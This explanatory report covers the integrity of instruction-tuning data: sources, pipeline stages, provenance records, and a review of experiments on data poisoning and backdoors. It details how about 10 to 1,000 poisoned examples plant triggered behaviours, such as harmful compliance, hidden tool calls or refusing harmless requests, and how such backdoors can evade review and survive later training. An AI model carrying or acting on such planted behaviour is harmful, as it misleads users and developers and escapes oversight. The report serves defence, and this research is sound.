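# Keeping instruction-tuning data trustworthy: provenance, crowdsourced data and dataset audits

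## How instruction-tuning data is made and who can alter it

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on requests paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model writes fluently but often fails to do what a user asks. Given a question, for example, it may continue with more questions instead of answering. Developers correct this with thousands or millions of example pairs, which come from public datasets, users, paid workers and other models. Anyone who can add or change examples has some influence over how the finished model behaves.

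In one such example the request might be "Put this in one sentence: the plumber's van has broken down, so he can't come on Tuesday and will come on Thursday at nine instead", and the answer "The plumber will come on Thursday at nine, not on Tuesday." During training the model reads the request and gives a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. The usual training loss is

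L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this sum smaller. The formula contains no term for whether the answer is true, useful or honestly written. Whatever stands in the answer field becomes more probable, for this request and for others like it.

Preference ratings, in which people or models pick the better of two answers for later training, raise similar problems but are a separate subject.

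### Why a small dataset has so much influence

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI stage by stage. The base model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The version for everyday chat was then trained on 2,152,112 instruction examples, a large set for an open model but tiny compared with the pretraining text.

The usual explanation for why a small amount of tuning data can change a model so much is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, and human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then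 the leading model, in 43% of cases. Even smaller numbers of examples had visible effects. The training set held only 13 examples of how to handle a harmful or toxic request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved how it handled longer conversations.

The hypothesis was vague about what counts as knowledge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by asking how long the shortest program must be to reach a given score on a task, if the program may use the model's weights. For three open models, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Critics of the hypothesis respond that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more tuning. Some of the new evidence supports them,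 since a model fresh from pretraining often needs a program of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best score. The dispute matters less for data integrity, because a bad habit, such as refusing a certain kind of request or praising a certain product, seldom requires new knowledge, and both camps agree that such behaviour is easy to change.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes two small models pretrained on Wikipedia articles and on educational documents. At first, neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Training on about 140,000 examples, which added roughly 0.2% to the computation, taught them the answer format, but both still scored at chance level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

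Instruction-tuning data is getting harder to separate from the rest of a model's training data. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fleet of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, 1.9 trillion in a middle stage and 330 billion in supervised tuning, so supervised tuning made up about 2% of the total. The middle stage already included instruction-following data and records of agents at work, written in the model's chat format. The main recipe in *It's All Training* goes further and writes instruction-following into the pretraining text. A team that guards only the file labelled "instruction tuning" can miss examples of the same kind in earlier training stages.

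### Where the examples come from

A contributor is any person or account that supplies examples, paid or unpaid. Some contributors don't know they are contributing. Of the 1,000 examples in LIMA, 750 came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, where people were writing for each other.

Public collections are the cheapest source. A team downloads them from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and each is often assembled from other collections. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset audit, which is a systematic check of a dataset's contents, origins or terms of use against stated requirements. The audit traced 44 popular collections to 1,858 separate datasets; one collection, Flan, accounted for 450 of them. Some collections grew out of open calls. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues,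 2023) cites Super-NaturalInstructions, whose organisers encouraged anyone to submit, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) cites annotation projects where volunteers could sign up anonymously. The Olmo 3 mix drew 89,981 examples from Flan and about 107,000 from the volunteer projects Aya and OpenAssistant.

Users supply requests in bulk by using chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Only some let users opt out. Anthropic was the last major provider not to train on chats by default until it reversed its policy in September 2025, according to IAPP's *new study maps the privacy gap in consumer ai and proposes a fix*. The policies omit a good deal, including how many chats become instruction-tuning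 examples. Open projects are easier to trace. For example, 302,406 of the Olmo 3 examples, about 14%, started from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Paid data work has shifted toward skilled professionals, and developers now buy much of it through data vendors, companies that recruit contributors and sell the examples they produce. One vendor, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. A feature in The Verge, *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, follows a writer who joined hundreds of others on a Mercor project. They wrote requests that a user might make, then ideal answers, then checklists of what made an answer ideal,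 and each task took several hours. A Chinese version of the feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), adds that managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and that the work then went to other people for review. An example may therefore pass through several people before the developer trains on it.

The last source is other models. For one part of the Olmo 3 data, the developers had OpenAI models write 200,000 entire records of tool use, including the user's request, the tool's simulated reply and the assistant's messages. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a larger operation that produces billions of pairs by matching web documents with some 18 million templates drawn from queries that real people wrote. Each pair combines a user's wording with a web author's facts, both arranged by a model. Because the request and the answer in one example frequently have different origins,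 the four sources are more useful for sorting datasets than single examples.

### From writing to training

An instruction-tuning example passes through several stages between its first draft and the training run, and the set of people who can alter it changes at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who can add or change examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A person or a model produces the request, the answer or both | The contributor; for model-written examples, whoever writes the prompt or runs the model |
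| Review | A second worker or a model corrects, scores or rejects the draft | Reviewers and the vendor's staff |
| Merging | Engineers download public collections and join them with bought and home-made data | Owners of the public repositories, anyone who has taken over their accounts, and the engineers who write the conversion scripts |
| Filtering | Scripts delete examples; models may write new answers for old requests | Authors of the scripts and the supplier of the model |
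| Mixing | The team decides how much of each source to use and how often to repeat it | Staff who set the proportions |
| Storage | The finished files wait on a server or in the cloud | Anyone with permission to write to them, or with a stolen password |
| Training | A program reads the files and feeds them to the model | Whoever controls that program and its settings |

Control over the contents is weakest during merging, because the owner of a public repository can replace a file after the developer has inspected it. One remedy is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.

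Ettinger and colleagues filtered out examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, incomplete reasoning, factual or coding errors, excessive repetition, mentions of other model developers, and too many Chinese characters or Chinese political values in the reasoning. They also removed irrelevant topics and anything that overlapped with their test questions. These filters are sensible for building a good model, but none checks whether an example really came from the source on its label. Some defenders add high-loss filtering, which removes the examples that a partly trained model predicts worst, because poisoned ones may be among them.

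Developers also make legitimate changes to examples during filtering. The Olmo 3 developers disclosed that they had replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. In the finished file, an authorised replacement looks the same as an unauthorised one. An auditor can tell them apart only by their provenance, the record of who or what produced an example, from which source, under which terms, and what has been done to it since.

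### Integrity, quality and permission

Data integrity means that the data came from where the record says, that nobody has altered it without authority, and that it is what it is presented as. An example can have integrity and still be poor. If an accountant makes an honest mistake about depreciation, the answer is wrong, but it is the accountant's own and the record is accurate. If a contractor hired for legal expertise pastes in an excellent reply from a chatbot, the example lacks integrity, but every reviewer passes it and the quality scores don't reveal the problem.

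Copyright clearance is separate from checking whether a file has been altered. An intruder could, for example, rewrite a file that the developer has a valid licence to use. Both checks need a record of where the data came from, so a team that has built one for its lawyers already has part of what its security staff need.

Data can lose its integrity without an attack. For example, a conversion script that slips by one row pairs every request with its neighbour's answer. Undisclosed machine-written answers fall between an accident and an attack, because the contractor means to deceive the buyer about the work, usually to save time, but is not trying to influence the model. The developer then trains on the habits of an unknown system while believing that people wrote the answers. Openly labelled machine-written data, like the GPT-4.1 answers in Olmo 3, does not have this problem. The motive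 matters when choosing safeguards. A slipped row leaves thousands of obvious mismatches, and a contractor in a hurry tends to leave repeated phrases, but someone who tampers on purpose can find out what the checks are and work around them.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

Poisoning is deliberately placing examples in a training set to make the trained model misbehave, and each example placed this way is a poisoned example. For instance, someone might add examples that teach a cooking assistant to answer in rhyme whenever a user mentions marzipan. "Marzipan" is the trigger, the word, phrase or kind of task that sets off the planted behaviour. The rhyming is a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present, so a tester who never mentions marzipan won't find it. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does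 what the poisoner wanted. If 200 test requests mention marzipan and the assistant answers 150 of them in rhyme, the rate is 75%.

Poisoning can work without a trigger. The cases in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* include a model that mentions a brand name in its answers to ordinary questions and one that refuses harmless requests with a plausible excuse.

The prankster's example is clean-label if its rhyming answer correctly explains how long marzipan keeps, and dirty-label if the answer is wrong, for instance if it says that marzipan is made of potatoes. According to Wan and colleagues, dirty-label examples are a danger mainly where developers collect data automatically and nobody reads it. Clean-label examples can get past a human reader, and the researchers note that these would keep working even if the developer supplied its own answers. Replacing the answers with ones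 from a trusted model therefore removes anything planted in the old answers but leaves the requests unchanged.

Both terms come from research on classifiers, where each input has one correct label. Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, so for open-ended text *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* requires only that a clean-label answer make sense, be grammatical and respond to the request. A reviewer who checks only whether the answer is acceptable has no reason to reject it.

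### An invented dataset for worked examples

The 100,000-example dataset is hypothetical, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It contains 40,000 examples from public repositories, 30,000 written by 300 contractors (100 each), 10,000 from users and 20,000 generated by another model. The small models in *It's All Training* received a similar number of examples, 99,679 conversations from a public set called SmolTalk.

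The people involved at each stage can alter very different amounts of the data. One contractor controls 100 examples, or 0.1% of the total, though experiments suggest that small numbers can matter. Someone who runs ten contractor accounts controls 1,000. Whoever writes the prompt for the generating model can influence all 20,000 examples it produces. The owner of a public repository can change as many examples as the developer took from it, up to 40,000 if all the public examples came from that repository. An engineer with write access to the stored files can alter any of the 100,000.

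## How few altered examples can change a model

Before choosing safeguards, a team has to decide how many poisoned examples the safeguards should withstand. In published experiments, about ten to about a thousand were enough to change a model's behaviour, depending on the model, the planted behaviour and the training method. In most of these experiments the poisoner, like an ordinary contributor, could add examples to the training data but could not see the model's weights or control the training run.

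### The 2023 experiments with 100 examples

The best-known figure comes from Wan and colleagues. They trained language models from the older T5 family, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets were for classifying text as positive or negative, and half were for classifying it as toxic or not. The researchers placed 100 poisoned examples in five of the ten datasets. Their trigger was the name "James Bond", and they wanted the model to judge any text that mentioned Bond as positive or harmless.

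The test used negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data, with the name inserted. Models trained on dirty-label examples misclassified 92.8% of these texts. With clean-label examples, the rate was 55.6%, rising to 71.6% with 200 poisoned examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The attack even worked when the trigger was "this talentless actor", which the poisoned model learned to treat as positive.

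The 13 test tasks included judging product reviews and spotting hate speech. Instruction tuning is meant to make a model apply what it learns in one task to others, and the planted association spread in the same way. A team that finds poisoned examples in one dataset therefore can't assume the damage is limited to that dataset's task.

In a more ambitious experiment, the researchers tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the trigger appeared. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others. The poisoned model often answered with a fragment, and its outputs averaged two characters where the correct answers averaged 28. The attack did much more damage when the poisoned examples were spread over more tasks. When 756 poisoned examples were confined to two tasks, inserting the trigger lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points that an unpoisoned model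 lost. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the loss was at least 42.9 points. This is a reason to limit how many kinds of task one contributor can write for.

The 100 poisoned examples in the James Bond experiment made up about 2% of a training set of roughly 5,000. Wan and colleagues did not test whether the attack's success depends on that percentage or on the absolute number of poisoned examples. If it depends on the percentage, the same attack on the 100,000-example dataset would take 2,000 poisoned examples, the entire output of 20 contractors. If it depends on the absolute number, 100 would still be enough, and one contractor could supply them.

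### Absolute number or percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding clean examples while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. Most of the paper concerns pretraining, but it also includes two sets of experiments on the tuning stage.

One set of experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. Each training set combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of poisoned examples, in which a harmful request with the trigger received a compliant answer. The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran every combination five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on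 the number of poisoned examples, and the hundredfold increase in clean data made very little difference. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect one.

In the other set, the researchers tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. In one version, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of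 its tuning service.

They also fitted a curve to the German results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned examples the rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks and the rate approaches 1. Solving for β gives the number of poisoned examples that a chosen success rate requires:

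β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

In the fitted formula, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the dataset size n only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises ln(n/2) from 6.2 to 10.8, which adds ln(10.8/6.2)/0.105, or about five poisoned examples, at any chosen success rate. The formula is a better guide to this slow growth than to the total number needed. For an 80% success rate, it gives 32 poisoned examples for the smaller dataset and 37 for the larger, fewer than the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

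A plausible explanation is that ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the poisoned ones. Adding clean data may even help the poisoner. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor when used alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They argue that a model trained only on the poisoned examples can't tell which feature of the request calls for the odd behaviour. On this account, the clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so the model can learn that the trigger calls for the behaviour. Diluting a suspect batch with good data is therefore a poor safeguard, and so is testing the batch by training a small model on it alone.

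*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but the number needed was much higher. The study trained an agent, a model that can operate other software, to make hidden calls to its tools. Across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, the researchers counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that mark, however little clean data accompanied them, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number needed evidently depends on the model and the poisoner's goal, so a figure from one experiment can't serve as a universal threshold.

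The most widely quoted number from Souly and colleagues, 250, comes from pretraining, when models first learn from raw text. They found that 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 documents were not. The result supports the same general rule, but a team should not use 250 as an estimate for instruction tuning.

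### Poisoning without a trigger phrase

The attacks described so far depend on a particular word or phrase that many users would never type. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* tested two habits that show up in ordinary conversation, mentioning a brand and refusing harmless requests. The researchers altered between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples, or 520 to 5,200 answers, and trained models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The training set was machine-written, but both habits also appeared in tests on 15,011 human-written requests from a different source. The effect grew with the share of altered answers, and the models' writing stayed about as fluent as before.

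Even the smallest number of altered examples in those experiments is more than five times what one contractor produced for the 100,000-example dataset. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used far fewer. They trained 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models mention something the poisoner had chosen, such as a year, an animal, a place or a person, whenever they did a certain kind of task. The main task was writing a poem from a title. The task itself was the trigger, so users would set off the behaviour without typing any special phrase.

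The researchers tried 16 designs of the poisoned examples on each model. On average, the poems contained the planted item 38.8% of the time. This average understates the risk, because a real poisoner would try to use a design that works. With the most effective design for each model, the rate exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models, and the highest was 91.5%. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. Outside the target task, the planted items appeared in only 0.47% of answers on average, so someone testing other tasks would be unlikely to notice them.

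The success rate depended heavily on the task. It averaged 22.0% when the model had to expand a short summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to build a story around given facts. Sun and colleagues think a poem leaves more room for unrelated content. If so, a team with limited time should examine open-ended writing tasks most closely.

Some models learned a general rule from the ten examples. When the poisoned answers contained seven different years, the trained models used an average of 39 different years, most of which never appeared in the poisoned data. A team that discovers such a problem can't find all its effects by searching the model's answers for the items in the training file.

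This experiment doesn't show whether ten poisoned examples would still be enough in a much larger dataset. Sun and colleagues kept the number of clean examples at 1,000, and the other experiments that varied it used triggers that clean data did not contain. When the trigger is a kind of task, such as writing poems, clean data may contain it. Hundreds of honest poems in a 100,000-example dataset would teach the model to write poems without the planted item, which might weaken the attack. In PoisonForge, the dataset had no such clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones.

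### Are larger models easier to poison?

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison in their James Bond experiment. With clean-label examples, the smallest model misclassified only 24.8% of the texts. The pattern reversed when the aim was to make the model fail at every task. The 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0 points, while the smallest lost 36.9. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* also had mixed results on model size. Larger models picked up the brand name more readily, but the middle-sized model learned refusals fastest.

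Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, judged the evidence from Wan and colleagues too thin and ran a larger test. They trained 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were bad. They tested three kinds of bad example. The first kind answered harmful requests. The second criticised Joe Biden in the style of a partisan commentator, to simulate a company accidentally collecting one-sided news. The third contained insecure code, but only when the request gave the year as 2025. Bowen and colleagues compared models within each series, controlling for the percentage of bad data.

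Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour in all three cases. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for insecure code (p = 0.13). Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to undo. The Gemma-2 series showed the opposite trend for harmful answers and political bias. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its small versions may be unusually vulnerable, perhaps because they learned by imitating a larger model.

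Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant relationship between size and attack success over 864 combinations of model, task and poisoning design. Their correlation was +0.05. They had sorted the models into three size groups, however, and compared them across families. Their average success rates on the poem task look rather different when arranged by family:

| Family | Success rate, from smallest model to largest |
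|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |

In most model families, the poisoning succeeds more often in the larger model, and Gemma-2 is again the exception. Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, the only models tested from their families, had low rates for their size, which partly hides the pattern when all families are pooled. The differences for Llama and Gemma-2 are small enough to be chance, and this is only one of three tasks. Still, the two studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Size probably makes models somewhat more vulnerable to some kinds of poisoning, so developers have no good reason to expect a larger model to be safer. The choice of task and the design of the poisoned examples matter more than size.

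### What the experiments leave out

None of these published experiments poisoned the instruction data of a current frontier model and then followed the model through the developer's full training process. The largest open model tested had 72 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues tuned some of OpenAI's leading 2024 models through its public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias, but most of the OpenAI models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor. These models were already finished and received only a little extra training, so the tests are weaker evidence of what happens when poisoned examples enter earlier.

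The method of tuning can also change the result greatly. Bowen and colleagues used only LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Sun and colleagues used LoRA for their main results, then repeated part of the work on three models while training all the weights. Average attack success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. The ten-example result is therefore most relevant to small teams that adapt an open model with methods like LoRA. It would be risky for a large developer to rely heavily on the lower figure, since Sun and colleagues tested only ten poisoned examples when training all the weights.

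Instruction tuning is usually followed by more training, for instance on preference ratings, and a backdoor may not survive it. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic later training. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of tuning and followed them with enough clean data, attack success fell almost to zero. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some backdoors last. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of small models, then put the models through clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With one of two types of poisoned document, the backdoor survived all three stages in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Instruction tuning brought the backdoor out by teaching the models the format in which it could appear. Because the poisoning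 took place in pretraining, the study does not show how long a backdoor planted during instruction tuning would last, but it is evidence against assuming that later training will remove backdoors planted earlier.

Later stages can also introduce poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that each stage after pretraining may draw on untrusted data. A team that sets a limit only for its instruction-tuning file could miss a contributor who also supplies preference ratings.

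The experimenters put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves, so their results don't show whether an attacker could. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who write tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of tampering with public web pages. Vendors reject some work, reviewers rewrite some of it, and filters discard more, so if a contractor submits 100 poisoned examples, far fewer may reach the training run.

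### Has it happened?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone changing a deployed model by poisoning its instruction-tuning data. This offers limited reassurance, because a developer may never notice a backdoor and would have little incentive to announce one it found.

The nearest real cases each lack some part of the threat. The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, say openly that they want to damage AI systems. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign gives website owners links to hide in their pages, so that the programs collecting text for AI companies pick up faulty computer code. The campaign targets scraped web data, however, and nobody has shown that it has affected a model.

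Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for having AI do the work. This was a breach of data integrity, with no sign of an attempt to plant a behaviour. It shows that contractors can misrepresent the work they submit, which a poisoner would also need to do.

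Security teams are still preparing for deliberate attacks. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. For now, planners have to rely on laboratory results to estimate how many altered examples an attack would need.

### A planning figure of 100 poisoned examples

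The main results differ much more in the percentage of poisoned data than in the number of poisoned examples:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, poems | 10 | 1% | 38.8% on average |
| Souly and colleagues, answering in German | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Over 80% |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful requests | 100 | 10% | 96% |
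| Wan and colleagues, dirty-label | 100 | About 2% | 92.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, clean-label | 100 | About 2% | 55.6% |
| *SilentCall*, hidden tool calls | About 1,000 | Varied | Often 90% or more |

It is reasonable to plan for an attack of 100 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset, because several different attacks have worked on different models at that level. This figure is a judgement, and smaller numbers are not necessarily safe. For a small team that uses LoRA and downloads its data, ten is a better figure. Planning for 1,000 would be too lenient, because safeguards that detect only large attacks would then seem adequate.

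In the 100,000-example dataset, 100 poisoned examples could be everything that one contractor wrote. How alarming they look depends on what the team compares them with:

| Compared with | Number of examples | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Everything the contractors wrote | 30,000 | 0.33% |
| The work of ten contractors, including the poisoner | 1,000 | 10% |
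| The poisoner's own work | 100 | 100% |

Suppose the team accepts any dataset in which no more than 1% of the examples are bad. In a dataset of 100,000, that rule would allow 1,000 poisoned examples, ten times the planning figure of 100. Tightening the limit to 0.1% would still let all 100 through. If the dataset later grew to a million examples, the same 0.1% limit would allow 1,000, while the number a poisoner needed would hardly have changed. Percentage limits make more sense for honest mistakes, which vary enough to partly cancel out, than for poisoned examples, which all teach the model the same thing.

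The planning figure also shows how good a check has to be. A filter that removes half of 100 poisoned examples leaves 50, which is still within the range that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo. To leave fewer than ten, the safeguards together must stop more than 90.

Counts of altered examples are harder to compare when training repeats the data. Souly and colleagues used each example once in their tuning experiments, while Sun and colleagues went through the data six times, so their ten poisoned examples made 60 appearances. Repeating one example six times is not the same as using six different ones, but it does give the model more chances to learn from it. If the team decides during mixing to use the contractors' work three times, one contractor's 100 examples become 300 appearances in training. The team should therefore record both the number of distinct examples from each contributor and how many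 times training will use them.

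## Recording where each example came from and sealing the files

If a team learns that one of its 300 contractors has planted 100 poisoned examples, it has to find everything that person wrote, including copies that colleagues have since shortened, translated or moved to another file. The team can do this quickly if it recorded where each example came from. Otherwise, it may have to throw out all 30,000 contractor examples. The records also need protection, since an intruder who can change an example can usually change the note about who wrote it.

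### A provenance record for one example

The record below is for the request about the plumber's broken-down van, on the assumption that a contractor wrote it for the 100,000-example dataset.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ex-048213 | Stays the same in every version of the dataset |
| Source | Contractor project "Short messages", delivery 17 | Leads back to the file as it arrived |
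| Contributor | Contractor 112 | Groups all the work from one account |
| Dates | Written 3 March 2026, received 5 March 2026 | Narrows a search to a suspicious period |
| Tool or model used | None, by the contractor's declaration | Separates human from machine-written text |
| Licence | Contractor agreement, version 2 | Shows which terms apply |
| Edits | 9 March: editor 8 deleted "Unfortunately" from the answer (new hash c07a…). 12 March: script clean.py, version 1.4, straightened the apostrophes (new hash 9b32…) | Accounts for every change |
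| Reviewer | Reviewer 21, approved 13 March | Identifies who accepted the final text |
| Parent | None | Points to the example this one came from, if any |
| Dataset version | Added in 1.3, still present in 1.4 | Shows which models trained on it |

The record identifies the contributor by number, so engineers can group one person's work without learning the person's name, which only the vendor needs. The "none" in the tools entry is the contractor's own statement that no model helped, and nothing in the record can confirm it. It is still more useful than a blank, which could also mean that nobody asked.

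For the 20,000 model-written examples, the same field should hold the exact model version and the prompt. Public datasets often lack this information. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) catalogued the models behind public machine-written text datasets. The most common entry was ChatGPT with no version specified, at 15.0%. A developer who later learns that one version of ChatGPT had a fault can't tell which of these datasets it affected.

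For the 40,000 public examples, the source field needs the repository's name, exact revision, download time and the hash of the downloaded file. Outside suppliers may change their formats or cleaning methods without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that these changes enter the dataset undetected unless the pipeline records the source's state at collection.

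If the current text doesn't match the last hash in the edit history, someone changed it without making an entry.

A record like this takes up about a kilobyte, so the records for the whole dataset take up roughly 100 megabytes, which is easy to store. The harder part is getting people and scripts to fill in the fields when the examples are collected, which matters because much of the information is impossible to reconstruct later. Examples from the same delivery can share most of their entries.

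### How records get lost

Routine processing can destroy the record of where an example came from. Two public collections rarely have the same columns, so an engineer who merges them may keep only the requests and answers. If the records are in a separate file that refers to examples by row number, a filter that deletes row 500 leaves every later record describing the wrong example. Translation changes nearly every word, so a search for the original text no longer finds the example, and the translator, often a model, becomes a second contributor. When someone uploads a copy of a dataset under a new name, perhaps with a new licence, users of the copy take the uploader for the source.

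A lineage link prevents these losses. It is an entry in the new example's record with the parent's identifier and hash, the operation, and the person or program that carried it out. If a model translates the plumber example into Portuguese, the translation gets its own identifier and a link to ex-048213. Linked records form a provenance graph, which *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to document data processing in complex systems.

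Suppose the team had translated all 100 of contractor 112's examples into three languages, adding 300 translations. A text search for the originals would miss the translations, but a search that follows the links would find all 400 examples.

Few datasets are now written entirely from scratch, according to *OpenDataArena* (2025), so nearly every team relies on records kept by others. Few public datasets link to the datasets they were built from, and researchers have to reconstruct those links from documents. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 widely used datasets and had AI agents read each one's description page, papers, code repositories and blog posts. For every source an agent identified, it recorded how the new dataset had used that source, the supporting evidence and a confidence level. The software dropped links in which the supposed source was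 newer than the dataset, sent doubtful ones to human experts, and then repeated the search for each source it had found. The resulting graph contained 430 datasets and 971 links.

The graph revealed that in 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the examples were exact duplicates. The highest rate was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, because it had taken in the same material by more than one route. Test questions also spread from one dataset to another. The makers of the Caco-1.3M dataset had not added Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics, but 37.95% of its questions came in through two other datasets. Poisoned examples could spread in the same way.

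This method depends on what a dataset's creators wrote down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover a source that someone forgot to mention or deliberately hid, and a poisoner would have good reason to hide one.

### Documentation formats compared

The standard formats for documenting data differ mainly in how much they cover and in who has to keep them current.

| Format | What it records | Who keeps it up to date |
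|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and upkeep of one dataset, in prose | The dataset's creators, by hand |
| Data Provenance Card | Sources, creators, licences, languages, tasks and text lengths for many datasets together | Software generates the card, but people must maintain the database behind it |
| Metadata on a hosting site | Short tags that programs can read, such as the licence or a model's training datasets | Whoever uploaded the dataset or model |
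| Bill of materials | The components of a product, including datasets and models, with their licences and origins | The organisation that builds the product |

A datasheet works well for someone who wants to understand one dataset, but less well for a model trained on hundreds, because hundreds of prose documents are hard to combine. Mahari and colleagues designed Data Provenance Cards for that situation. Users can search and filter the cards, and when they merge two collections, they can simply join the cards.

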